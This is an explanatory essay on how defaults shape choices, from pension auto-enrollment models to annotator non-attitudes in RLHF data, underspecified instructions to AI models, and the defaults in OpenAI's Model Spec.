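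Nine firms is a small sample, and employees in plans run by the investment company Vanguard accept escalation more often, about 60% of the time. But when Choi and colleagues adjusted for this higher rate, the estimated effect at the firms with escalation rose by only 0.4% of income. They also cite Taha Choukhmane's research on 46 plans, which found that among workers who stay at a firm, automatic enrollment stops adding to total contributions after the first year.

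An employee who raises her rate from 0% to 6% in her second year was probably somewhat inclined to save all along, and the default only delayed her. Someone who cashes out her account when she changes jobs is harder to interpret. She may never have wanted the savings, or the same present bias that kept her in the plan may have led her to spend them.

### What leaving a default costs

Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity*, propose a model that separates what people do about a default from how well off they end up. Let u(x) be how good option x is for a person, measured in dollars for convenience. Let d be the default and "best" the option she would choose if leaving cost her nothing. She leaves the default only if

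u(best) − u(d) > g.

Here g is the as-if cost, the cost she behaves as though she pays for leaving. It is whatever amount makes the formula fit her behavior, so it can be large even if leaving would do her no harm. Her welfare after leaving is

u(best) − p·g,

where p is the share of the as-if cost that really matters to her, from 0 (none of it) to 1 (all of it).

Suppose the employee would gain $500 by switching from 3% to her best rate, and her as-if cost is $2,000. She stays because $500 is less than $2,000, whatever share p of that cost is real. If someone made her choose, she would gain $500 and pay a real cost of p × $2,000, so she would be better off if p is below 0.25. At p = 0.1 she would come out $300 ahead, and at p = 0.5 she would lose $500.

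What p is depends on why she stays, and the model accommodates several explanations:

| Why she stays | Value of p |
|---|---|
| Leaving takes effort, and she judges the effort correctly | 1 |
| She overestimates the effort | Between 0 and 1 |
| She has present bias | The fraction of their value at which she counts later benefits |
| Leaving feels like a loss | Disputed, from 0 to 1 |
| She sticks with the status quo out of habit | 0 |
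| She never notices that there is a choice | 0 |

For present bias, suppose the paperwork is a $100 nuisance and a person counts later benefits at half their value. She won't do it for a later benefit of less than $200, so g is $200, the real cost is $100, and p is 0.5. The model covers advice only if people either follow it or ignore it. Someone who follows an uninformative default because she treats it as a recommendation has a p of 0, because she would lose nothing by ignoring it.

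The model rules out anchoring, in which the default pulls even active choosers toward it. Suppose an employer raises the default pension contribution from 3% to 6%. If leaving the default takes a fixed amount of effort, fewer people should choose 8%, because some who used to make the effort will decide that 6% is close enough. If the default acts as an anchor, more people should choose 8%, at least when 8% is close enough to the new default. Goldin and Reck find the first pattern in data on pension contributions, charitable gifts, taxi tips and office thermostats. This suggests that people who leave a default often have a reasonably firm idea of what they want, though anchoring may still happen in some settings.

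### Forcing a choice or minimizing opt-outs

An employer who doesn't know what her staff want could refuse to set a default and require everyone to choose a rate before starting work. Compared with a default d, this changes nothing for people who would have left d anyway. Each person who would have stayed gains

u(best) − u(d) − p·g.

If p is 0, forcing a choice harms nobody, because everyone gets her best option at no real cost. If p is 1, it can't help anyone, because people kept the default only when their gain from switching was no bigger than g. So forcing a choice is the best policy when p is close enough to 0 and the worst when it is close enough to 1. The exception is when everyone wants the same option, since the employer can then make that the default.

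In 2003, Thaler and Sunstein suggested choosing the default that the fewest people opt out of. In Goldin and Reck's model, this rule of thumb works well when p is high, if preferences are spread symmetrically around a single peak and are unrelated to people's as-if costs. Most people then get something close to what they want, and few incur the as-if costs of opting out. Otherwise the rule can lead to a poor default, because it is based on how many people stay with the default and not on how well it suits them.

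Goldin and Reck estimated the model for an American firm that added 50 cents for each dollar its employees contributed, up to 6% of their pay. The average as-if cost was $2,028 for someone on the median salary of $40,000, and a tenth of employees behaved as if leaving the default would cost them more than $6,000. Among defaults from 0% to 15%, 6% was best whatever the value of p, and it also minimized opt-outs.

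Once the employer could also force a choice, the best policy did depend on p. Making everyone choose was better when p was below about 0.08, and a 6% default was better when p was above that. The threshold is 8% of the average as-if cost, or about $160. It is probably so low because a 6% contribution earns the full employer match, so people who stay at that default have little to gain from choosing for themselves.

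Goldin and Reck lean toward making employees choose, because they think it is implausible that the real cost of choosing is more than $160. At the median wage of $19 an hour, that would equal over eight hours of an employee's time, and the form takes less than an hour. However, researching the options takes longer, and people may dislike the task enough to pay to avoid it.

Forcing a choice is also the riskier policy. Whatever the value of p, the 6% default leaves employees $160 to $200 a year short of the ideal, in which everyone gets her best rate for free. Forcing a choice costs them nothing if p is 0 but $1,760 if p is 1. A planner who thought every value of p equally likely would expect employees to lose 2.3% of earnings if forced to choose, compared with 0.4% under the default. An employer should therefore make people choose if it is fairly sure that the cost is mostly imaginary, but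 not if it has no idea.

This assumes that people choose well when they choose actively. If they also save too little when they pick their own rate, forcing them to pick becomes less attractive. In Goldin and Reck's estimates, forcing a choice is never the best policy once active choosers fall short of their ideal saving by about 7% on average, even if p is 0. So the employer has to decide how far to trust her employees' active choices as well as their passive ones.

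### Why choices don't reveal p

Choice data can't settle the matter because only g affects whether someone leaves the default, while p appears only in the formula for her welfare afterward. Two employees might have the same preferences and the same as-if cost of $2,000, but the first finds financial decisions agonizing and the second just never opens her mail. They would make identical choices under every default the employer could set, so data on their contribution rates couldn't distinguish them. Yet forcing them to choose would hurt the first and might help the second.

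Other evidence can narrow the range. A researcher could look at what people pay someone else to do their taxes, estimate how long the pension form takes, or ask people how they feel after opting out. She could also investigate why people stick with defaults. Goldin and Reck cite studies of health insurance in which the as-if cost of switching plans fell from thousands of dollars to hundreds after researchers accounted for inattention, and an experiment in Afghanistan in which the mental effort of choosing a savings plan played an important part. But if people stay with the default because they don't want to think about their pensions, someone still has to decide whether making them think about it is a real harm.

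Even g is less certain than a figure like $2,028 suggests, because the estimate depends on how much the researcher thinks people gain by leaving the default. Choi and colleagues describe a model by Choukhmane in which a switching cost of only $250 can explain employees' behavior. In that model, new employees lose little by waiting, since they can save more later and wouldn't keep all of the employer's contributions if they left the job soon. Two hours of work at $19 an hour is about 2% of $2,028 but 15% of $250. The threshold for p would also change, so the lower switching cost doesn't reverse Goldin and Reck's conclusion, but it makes the case for forcing a choice look less secure.

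### In defense of minimizing opt-outs

In 2015, Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov estimated the best pension default under several explanations of why people stick with the default. The best default hardly changed from one explanation to another. Setting the default to minimize opt-outs did little harm even when it wasn't the best policy, so they judged it a reasonable rule of thumb.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Goldin and Reck also found that 6% was best for any p if the employer had to pick an ordinary default. The disagreement is about whether to include forcing a choice among the options. Bernheim and his coauthors excluded default rates extreme enough to push nearly everyone to choose, because those rates exceeded the legal limits on contributions. Goldin and Reck reply that an employer can make choosing a condition of the job. They also note that the earlier study's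 welfare estimates assumed p was roughly 0.01, which by Goldin and Reck's figures would favor making people choose.

Bernheim and Mueller Gastell (2020), in *Optimal Default Options*, later gave the rule a more general defense. Suppose that the harm from being stuck at the default grows with the square of its distance from a person's ideal rate, that ideal rates are spread evenly around the default, and that everyone has the same g. People stay if their harm is at most g. Among those who stay, then, the harm runs from zero for someone whose ideal is exactly the default up to g for someone on the verge of leaving. Because the harm follows a parabola, its average is g/3. Staying saves each of them a real cost of p·g. So the default does more good than harm if

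p·g > g/3, or p > 1/3.

They prove that this threshold holds quite generally as the costs of leaving the default become small. Preferences don't have to be evenly spread overall, because any smooth distribution is nearly flat over a short enough range. When costs and biases differ between people, the employer should give some opt-outs more weight than others. Counting them equally still works if people's ideal rates, and how much they mind not getting those rates, are unrelated to their costs and biases. In simulations, the results were still a fairly good guide when the costs were substantial.

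The threshold depends on how closely the default matches what people want. A threshold of 1/3 is much higher than Goldin and Reck's 0.08, which would count against the rule if the threshold were fixed. In a simulation by Goldin and Reck, where ideal rates follow a bell curve centered on the default, it falls to about 0.2, because more of the people who stay are near their ideal. It can fall further if many people want exactly the same rate, such as the 6% that earns the full match, because a default at that rate gives them all what they want without any effort. Bernheim and Mueller Gastell show that in such cases, as the effort of opting out becomes small, minimizing opt-outs is best even when people greatly exaggerate that effort.

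The defense is therefore strongest where a single option is popular for a good reason. It is weaker for a setting like screen brightness, where tastes vary continuously and changing the setting takes only a moment. A designer who thought people kept the default brightness mostly out of inattention would have reason to make them choose.

### People without a best option

All of these models assume that everyone has a ranking of the options that doesn't depend on the default, but the employee may not have one. If she can't rank the rates between 4% and 10%, then u(best) is undefined within that range, and so is the gain from leaving a default of 5%. The question of how much of her as-if cost is real arises only if she has something to gain by leaving the default.

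Bernheim and Mueller Gastell acknowledge part of this problem. They treat opting out as a matter of paperwork and leave aside the effort people may need to understand their own preferences. If that effort is the main obstacle, they warn, people fined for accepting the default may opt out without much thought, for instance by picking a number close to it. The same could happen to an employee whose AI agent handles the paperwork but insists that she name a rate. If she says 6% just to end the conversation, she has made an active choice, but the agent still doesn't know what she prefers.

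Asking can still be worthwhile, because it may remind her of something she cares about or lead her to think the matter through for the first time. But her answer would then be a constructed preference, and a different question might have produced a different answer.

If an employee has no preference between saving 4% and saving 10%, she will probably stay at any default in that range. When her employer picks the default with the fewest opt-outs, the colleagues who do have a preference therefore determine the choice. If most of them want 6%, the employer sets the default at 6%, and she saves 6% too. That may be a sensible way to choose for her, especially if her colleagues' circumstances are like hers. But it assumes that what suits them is good enough for her, and her staying at the default is no evidence that it is.

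## How questions and framing shape the preferences AI is trained on

RLHF depends on annotators, whom AI developers pay to click on the answer they prefer. An annotator who has no opinion still has to click on something, and the developer can't tell her click from one that expresses a firm view. So a click, like a default left in place, may not reflect a preference, even though it looks like better evidence of one.

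### From the annotator's screen to the reward model

In the simplest version, an annotator reads a user's question and two possible answers, A and B, and picks the better one. The developer collects many such picks and uses them to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score r. The scores should predict the picks according to the formula

P(annotator picks A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

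If annotators pick answer A over answer B 75% of the time, the best-fitting gap between their scores is ln 3, or about 1.1. If annotators split evenly, the gap is zero. The developer then trains the language model to give answers that score highly.

If annotators can only pick one of two answers, their choice is recorded as a preference from the start, and the data don't show whether they cared. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), annotators could also mark two answers as equally good, and they did so for 39 of 96 pairs. If they had been forced to choose, all 39 would have been recorded as preferences.

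Adding a tie button helps, but the developer must then decide how to handle the ties. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, drop them before training because their method learns only from pairs with a winner. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, describe a method that counts a tie as half a win for each side. Suppose 20 of 100 annotators prefer A, 10 prefer B and 70 call it a tie. Dropping the ties gives A two-thirds of the remaining votes and a score gap of about 0.69. Splitting them gives A 55 votes to 45 and a gap of 0.20. Neither method can represent someone like the employee with the pension form, who finds neither option better but wouldn't call them equal.

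Annotators may also not be strongly attached to their choices. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports an experiment in which 50 annotators chose between answers and then had to justify their choices. The experimenters secretly swapped in the rejected answer four times for each annotator, and 39 of the 50 detected none of the swaps. Some people gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so they may have partly noticed, but they didn't object.

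### Answers without opinions

Survey researchers knew about this problem long before RLHF. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people answered the same political questions months apart, their answers on several issues were only weakly related. Many respondents apparently had no opinion but answered anyway. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that RLHF data contain non-attitudes too. They accept that people can reliably prefer a clearly better answer to a clearly worse one. Their concern is with questions about values, such as whether an answer is harmful, politically neutral or emotionally supportive. They sort annotators' responses into four types:

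| Type | Where the answer comes from | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | She has no preference but has to respond | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | She forms a judgment from whatever stands out at the time | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
| Measurement artifact | She misreads the task or misuses the scale | Fix the task or screen the annotators |
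| Genuine preference | She has a real view, though perhaps not yet a firm one | Use it for training |

Ghafouri and colleagues want developers to ask annotators a question more than once, because a single answer isn't enough to identify its type. Developers can repeat the question on another day, reword it, or show the two answers in the opposite order, and measure how often the annotator's responses match. On a 100-point scale, scores within 15 points of each other count as a match. Developers can also check whether the annotator's answers to different questions about the same value are consistent. Failing the repeat test suggests a non-attitude, and failing the rewording test suggests a constructed preference. None of the tests can detect annotators who are each consistent but interpret the task differently from one another. If one always reads "helpful" as "informative" and another always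 reads it as "comforting", both will pass.

### Conflicting scores in two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for conflicts in two existing datasets. In one of them, PRISM, people score chatbots' answers on a 100-point scale. The median annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart for 56% of the pairs of similar prompts she rated. These gaps may partly reflect the quality of the answers, since a chatbot can answer one prompt well and a similar one badly. Of the 136 conflicts they examined further, at most 65 involved identical answers, so in the rest the annotator may have just liked one answer more.

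The better evidence is 44 cases in which someone gave different scores to the same model's identical answer to the same prompt. The scores differed by 35 points on average. One annotator gave the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts, and one as a genuine but unsettled view. The constructed preferences included scores of 87 and 54 for a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. A reader could find that answer balanced one day and evasive the next.

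These labels are less certain than the scores. The coders decided partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, which helps explain why they classified all 18 cases involving greetings and other generic content as non-attitudes. But someone who moves a slider carelessly could produce the same three scores for a greeting. And because all 44 cases were conflicts, they can't show how common non-attitudes are among annotations in general.

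The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains people's ratings of how harmful prompts are, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts they considered equivalent. In 71% of comparisons, an annotator's two ratings were within 15 points of each other, but in 17% they were more than 30 points apart. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to maximize the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown.

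Those requests may not be equivalent, since maximizing power may sound like ordinary engineering to a layperson. In another pair, both prompts asked how to find weaknesses in an app, but only one added "without exploiting them". Yet when a prompt about self-injury included a similar reassurance, Ghafouri and colleagues treated it as a real difference in harm. Some annotators may therefore have been responding to information in the wording, as McKenzie and colleagues argued that people often do. That explanation is less convincing for four other pairs, in which one prompt was supposed to be clearly worse. In 8% of those comparisons, the annotator rated the milder prompt as more harmful by over 15 points.

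### Moral and scientific judgments over time

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, such as how many children depended on them and how many years of life a transplant would add. The analysis covers 404 people who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, in shuffled form so that people wouldn't remember them. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison.

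Someone who flipped a coin each time would depart from her own majority answer about 34% to 38% of the time over six to ten showings, so most participants did have leanings. Their answers were most consistent when seven of the eight details favored the same patient, and less consistent when the details conflicted. Participants also changed their answers more if they weighed more factors or took longer to decide. Carelessness alone is unlikely to explain that pattern, and Keswani and colleagues had already excluded anyone who failed an attention check.

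People with less stable preferences were harder to predict. Models trained separately on each person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable one. With a single model trained on everyone's choices, the gap was 5 points. For the least stable group, errors also tended to grow as more time passed after training.

Some participants relied on fewer factors as the sessions went on. They might have worked out what they cared about or just been getting tired. A developer would want to follow the first change and ignore the second, but the record of choices looks the same in both cases. Keswani and colleagues conclude that developers need to ask people for their reasons as well as their choices.

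Experts' scores vary too. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers at Duke University rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The average rose by 0.44 points on a 10-point scale, but a change that small could easily be chance (p = 0.12). There is stronger evidence that individuals were inconsistent, since their scores varied so much that only a change of more than about 4.4 points would clearly exceed the noise. Yet Zhang and colleagues found no significant change in how much weight the scientists gave to qualities like originality and clarity, so scientists can apparently keep the same standards and still score the same idea differently a few weeks later.

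Zhang and colleagues also tuned an AI system to the first round of ratings and had it select new ideas. These scored 0.29 points higher, but the gain vanished once they subtracted the change in each scientist's rating of the repeated idea. They take this to suggest that the improvement was temporary. However, the corrected estimate ranges from a loss of 0.77 points to a gain of 0.45, so it is unclear from this study whether the tuning worked.

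### Ratings, rankings and the wording of the task

Developers can ask annotators to score each answer separately instead of comparing two. The students in Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments favored one bet when choosing and another when pricing, so the two formats might well produce different preferences. In 2023, Bansal and colleagues found that ratings and rankings disagreed for 59% of 500 human comparisons. In 45% of the comparisons, one format produced a tie and the other a winner, and in only 14% did the two formats produce opposite winners.

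The format may not be the main cause of even that much disagreement. Bansal and colleagues compared one annotator's rankings with the majority of three others and found that they agreed about 63% of the time, with half credit where only one side called a tie. Scored the same way, their ratings and rankings also agree about 63% of the time, so switching formats seems to change the answers about as much as switching annotators.

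The format did affect which system looked better. Bansal and colleagues had a small language model write 64 answers to each question, then used one reward model trained on rankings and another trained on ratings to each pick the best answer. When people compared the chosen answers side by side with another model's, the rankings-trained model raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the ratings-trained model raised it by 5.3. When people scored each answer separately, the gains were 4.3 points for rankings and 5 for ratings. A developer who used only the side-by-side test would have concluded that rankings were clearly better.

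Those models are now very old, but separate scoring still hides differences. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that AI judges, which many developers now use in place of human annotators, often gave the better answer in a pair more than 8 out of 10. Some also gave the worse answers an average score between 7 and 8. Scores this close together often tie. Comparing answers side by side produces more winners, but some of them may win on differences nobody would otherwise have cared about.

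Changing the task can also change what annotators mean by "better". Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues showed people pairs of clips from a driving game with fixed points for coins, moves and reaching the goal. The car might earn more points in one clip but make better decisions about where to drive in the other. Training people to judge by a particular standard brought their answers close to it. Rewording the question had weaker effects, which were significant only for some standards and settings. The researchers recommend such methods for collecting data that suit the learning algorithm. That can be sensible, but the resulting preferences partly reflect a standard the developer chose.

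### Written instructions and past choices

*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) tested whether people could avoid these problems by telling the AI what they want in their own words. In the study, 267 American adults chose between 13 pairs of lotteries, wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them, and then made 13 new choices themselves. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, correctly predicted 74% of the new choices from the old ones and 71% from the instructions. It needed only two past choices to predict as accurately as it did from the instructions.

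The difference is less than half a question out of 13. It seems to come from the difficulty of putting preferences into words, because instructions written by an AI did about as well as the full set of choices. About half of the participants were more predictable from their choices, a quarter were more predictable from their instructions, and a quarter were equally predictable from either. Participants didn't know which group they were in, and when they had to pick one method for the agent to use, they did no better than guessing.

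Ellis and Huang judge instructions and past choices by how well each predicts what people choose, which may favor past choices. The instructions did worst for people whose choices often broke the rules of expected utility theory. Such a person might write "take the higher average payout" and then choose a guaranteed prize with a lower average. In this test, that counts as a failure of her instructions, but she might say that her choice was the mistake. When instructions and past choices favored different lotteries, Claude was more likely than GPT-5.4 to follow the instructions.

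### Weak preferences

A defender of RLHF can accept that people's answers vary. If someone picks A in 75% of contexts, she has a weak preference for A, and the formula represents it with a score gap of 1.1. If she picks A in 95% of contexts, the gap is 2.9. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on such weak preferences can be defensible.

The kidney study supports this reply, since people were more consistent when one patient had the stronger case. A small test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) also supports it. Ten people judged pairs of answers, then judged the same pairs again three days later. They favored the same answer in 34 of the 46 cases (74%) where they had first called it much better, but in only 17 of the 29 (59%) where they had called it slightly better. We would expect this gap if the stated strengths were real, although it could be chance in such a small sample.

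Even annotators with no preference may do little harm. Suppose 60 out of 100 annotators have a view and favor B by 36 to 24. If the other 40 click at random, B still wins by about 56 to 44. A reward model trained on these choices gets the direction right and only underestimates the strength of the preference.

Now suppose that B is the shorter answer, and 32 of the 40 people without a view click the longer one because it looks more thorough. A wins by 56 to 44, and the reward model learns the opposite of what people with a view wanted. More data won't fix this if new annotators have the same habit. A developer can cancel out a habit of clicking on the left by randomizing the order, but this doesn't work for length, which is part of the answer itself. A statistical model could correct for length, but the developer would have to decide how much of the preference for longer answers is habit,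 since some people do want more detail.

The reply therefore works when answers vary evenly around a real leaning, or when the developer can use randomization to cancel out whatever pushes them to one side, but it works less well when people with no view all tend to answer the same way.

### Which annotators to keep

In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Ghafouri and colleagues measured consistency by comparing how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they varied in random batches of that person's ratings. They describe the 13-point gap as the shift caused by filtering out inconsistent people, but if the halves are the same size, removing the less consistent one raises the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

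Filtering also changed the majority's judgment of whether some prompts were harmful. In simulations with panels of five annotators, that judgment flipped for 18.6% of prompts when the panels came only from the more consistent half. According to an appendix, this was 17 prompts, and 11 flipped when the panels came only from the less consistent half.

This measure of inconsistency doesn't use repeated questions, and it could count distinctions between prompts as inconsistency. An annotator who rates a mild prompt about animal cruelty at 20 and a brutal one at 90 will look less consistent than someone who rates both at 95. Strict annotators may look consistent partly because their ratings bunch near the top of the scale.

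The annotators whom the filter removed were more permissive on average than the others, so removing them would make the training data stricter about harm. If the two groups had held the same views on average, a developer could call the filter quality control. She might defend the stricter data by arguing that helping with something dangerous is worse than refusing something harmless, but that is a first-order value that doesn't follow from the annotators' consistency. She might instead argue that consistent people are better judges of harm, but she would need evidence about actual harm to show it. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves reward models at all.

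A similar filter on the kidney data would tend to remove people who weighed many factors and took longer to decide, giving more influence to those who relied on one or two. Even without a filter, the developer has to decide how to treat people who change their minds. Suppose someone favors patient A in the early sessions and patient B in the later ones. Training only on the latest session makes her look like a firm supporter of B, while pooling all the sessions makes her look undecided, though she may never have been.

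## How AI systems fill in what an instruction leaves unsaid

Most instructions that users give AI models are short. Suppose an employee types "Please sort out my pension form." She hasn't said which contribution rate or fund she wants, or whether the agent should check with her before submitting the form. Computer scientists call such a request underspecified, because several quite different results would satisfy it.

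A more detailed instruction leaves the agent fewer choices, but it still leaves some. If she asks for 6%, the agent has to pick a fund, and if she names the fund, it has to decide whether to mention the fees. The agent fills in whatever she leaves out from the model's training, a written policy of the model's developer, or the context, such as the rate she paid in her last job.

### Requirements that nobody stated

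Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how often models meet requirements that a prompt leaves out. They drew up 20 requirements for each of three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions), such as warning travelers about the weather. They kept a requirement if at least one of three human annotators thought it important. Each prompt in the main test stated ten of the 20. If an answer can either meet or miss each of the other ten, the prompt permits 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations.

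In 41.1% of cases, the model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. In the other 58.9%, it met the requirement less often, but may still have done so in, say, 80% of its answers. On average, accuracy was 22.6% lower when the prompt omitted a requirement than when the prompt stated it.

Models did best on unstated requirements about format, such as opening with a summary, and reliably met 70.7% of them. They reliably met 22.9% of the requirements that apply only in some situations, like the weather warning. Yang and colleagues think that format conventions are common enough for developers to have trained them into the models, while special cases are hard to predict.

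The annotators had decided in advance what mattered, so each answer could be marked right or wrong. That works for a developer who wants weather warnings and forgot to ask for them, but not for one who has never thought about the weather. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that developers sometimes omit a behavior because they don't care about it. Even then, the model will either include the warning or leave it out.

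### What changes with a new version

Behavior that a prompt doesn't specify is also less stable from one model version to the next. Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3 and found that accuracy fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. Answers from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o were 48% less likely to be easy to skim than those from the May version. A developer who had never asked for skimmable answers would have had little reason to test for them.

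Companies often make such changes on purpose. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list five changes to the tone or style of its "Instant" chat models between January and May 2026, including a more conversational default personality and, later, fewer bullet-heavy answers. In January, OpenAI also shortened two of the settings for how long a model reasons before it answers, and accidentally shortened a third, called "Extended", which it restored in early February. People who had chosen "Extended" had never specified how long the model should reason, and for more than three weeks they got less reasoning than before.

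### Why a longer prompt isn't enough

Stating every requirement is an imperfect remedy, because models can follow each one less reliably when a prompt contains many. Yang and colleagues found that models followed a single stated requirement 98.7% of the time on average. With 19 requirements in the same prompt, the figure fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for a smaller Llama model. Some of the requirements conflicted, but compliance also fell for others with no obvious conflict. For instance, GPT-4o's compliance with a request to use analogies and examples fell by 81.3%.

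These models are now old, and newer ones may easily follow 19 requirements. But a developer can still list only the requirements she has thought of.

Part of Yang and colleagues' remedy is to state fewer requirements in the prompt. A search program tries stating different combinations of requirements and keeps the one with the highest average accuracy over all the requirements, including the unstated ones. With the Llama model, this raised accuracy by 3.8% and made prompts 41% to 45% shorter, largely by dropping requirements that the model tended to meet anyway. But a shorter prompt relies more on the model's defaults, which may change in the next version. Yang and colleagues therefore advise developers to keep testing whether the model meets the requirements they no longer state.

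### Guessing from context

A model can also infer missing details from what came before. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi et al., 2026) tested this with a text-based block-building game. An instruction might ask for a stack of three green blocks and then for "a yellow stack", without giving its height. The natural guess is to repeat the last number and stack three yellow blocks. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 usually did this without being shown examples.

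The instructions came from two simulated speakers, each of whom gave 20, including 12 that omitted a color or a number. With "Pragmatic Pia", repeating the previous color or number was always right. With "Literal Lisa", it was right only four times out of 12. A correct structure earned 10 points and a wrong one cost 10, but the model could pay 5 points to ask a question first. If a guess is right with probability p, guessing earns on average

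10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10.

Asking earns 10 − 5 = 5, assuming the model then builds correctly, so asking is better whenever p is below 0.75. Since p is 1 for Pia and 1/3 for Lisa, a model that had learned both values would never question Pia and would question Lisa about every gap.

| Model | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% |
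| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% |

None of the models came close to that strategy. A few early questions to Pia would make sense, because the models had to learn that her omissions were safe, but Gemini kept asking her about nearly every gap. GPT-5.1 never asked Lisa a question when it could, even though its confidence ratings fell more with her than the other two models' ratings did in a separate experiment. In a pilot version where questions were free, models asked about almost every gap. How often they asked seems to have depended more on the price of a question and each model's general tendency to ask than on who was speaking.

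Lisa always had a particular structure in mind, so asking her could reveal it. The employee may have no rate in mind. If so, repeating the rate from her last job might still be sensible, but it would be a default taken from the status quo, because she would have no preference for it to match.

### Household robots and typical people

A robot told to "prepare an apple" must decide whether to wash it, whether to cut it and where to put it. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring the Unspoken*, cite earlier research for the claim that current models make such choices based on expectations about people in general. Their own experiments tested whether models could instead learn one person's habits from three examples of how that person did things in a simulated building.

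The researchers scored each plan by the number of steps someone would have to add, remove or replace to turn it into the plan that fitted the user. For preferences about how to handle and store things, GPT-5.5 was off by 6.07 steps on average when it planned directly from the examples. This fell to 2.41 when it first put the user's preference into words, and to 0.14 when the researchers told it the preference. So the model could plan almost perfectly once it knew what a person wanted, but had trouble working that out from the examples. GPT-5.5 read written logs of the person's actions instead of watching video, so errors in reading video can't explain this.

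All the language models also carried out the literal instruction more than 95% of the time, so a test that checked only whether the robot had prepared the apple would have missed the problem. But Xu and colleagues built a preference into every set of examples, and a real person's repeated behavior may not reflect one. Someone who cuts up her apple three days in a row may like it that way, or she may have done it because the knife was already out.

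### What OpenAI writes down

AI companies also publish policies on what their models should do when a user leaves something unspecified. The defaults described here come from the October 27, 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*. OpenAI has updated the document since, including on August 18, 2026, but its summaries mainly describe changes on other subjects, such as teenage users and false premises, along with small unspecified edits.

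OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a default as the assistant's "best guess" at how to behave when neither the user nor the developer has specified a preference. A developer here is a company that builds its own product on OpenAI's model. The assistant can change its default tone and style based on hints. If someone asks it to talk like a realistic pirate, it may swear, even though the request didn't mention swearing. Truthfulness and objectivity are also defaults, but the assistant should abandon them only when explicitly instructed to. Users and developers can't change the hard rules, such as the one against helping to make a bomb. If two of the most basic rules conflict, the assistant should do nothing, which gives inaction a special status.

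When a request is unclear, OpenAI wants the assistant to make a safe guess, state its assumptions and ask questions where appropriate. It should be more careful when it acts in the world, because it may not be able to undo a mistake. In one example, a user asks it to book a business trip to London. Before booking, the assistant proposes non-stop flights and a total budget of $4,000, neither of which the user had mentioned, and asks for corrections. OpenAI doesn't want it to ask about every trivial step, partly because users might get into the habit of approving everything. Even one request for approval carries some of that risk, because a traveler with no budget in mind could easily accept $4,000, just as the employee said 6% sounded about right.

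To avoid trivial questions, the assistant should generally assume that users have goals like those of an "average, reasonable human being". But what is average may differ from what is reasonable. Suppose most people in the employee's position save 3%, which would leave them short of money in old age, and 8% would be more prudent. An agent that follows the average enters 3%, while one that follows what is reasonable might enter 8%. Surveys can measure the average, but deciding which rate is reasonable requires a judgment about how much security in old age matters.

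OpenAI also tells the assistant to assume that users have a weak preference for self-actualization, kindness, the pursuit of truth and the general flourishing of humanity, unless their instructions or other evidence suggest otherwise. Most users probably do care about these things. But if a user has no view on one of them, the assistant is acting on OpenAI's list rather than on her preferences.

### Alternatives that OpenAI rejected

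The *Model Spec* pairs many good answers with bad ones, which makes it fairly easy to see what OpenAI decided against. In one example, a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. The good answer provides the plan and mentions the heavy regulation, while the bad one starts with ethical questions for the founder to consider. OpenAI bases this choice on intellectual freedom and on not judging users. Someone who preferred the second answer would be giving more weight to the people who will smoke the cigarettes. The user hasn't mentioned ethics, so either answer is compatible with her request.

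In another example, a user asks the assistant to unsubscribe him from newsletters he doesn't read and delete old promotional emails. The good answer offers to show him the list first and to archive the emails instead of deleting them, while the bad answer just goes ahead. OpenAI puts protecting him from an irreversible mistake ahead of saving his time, even though he asked for the emails to be deleted. That seems right if the inbox holds ten years of correspondence, but a little overcautious if it is full of expired coupons.

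Under OpenAI's rule about objectivity, an assistant may change its factual stance only if the user explicitly asks, so that the change is out in the open. If a user's remarks suggest that she doubts some scientific finding, the assistant may not gradually adjust its account of the facts to suit her, as it might adjust its tone. Many users would find that more agreeable, but OpenAI puts transparency ahead of pleasing them. A user who never mentions objectivity therefore gets it, whether or not she would have chosen it.

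### Reasons for having written defaults

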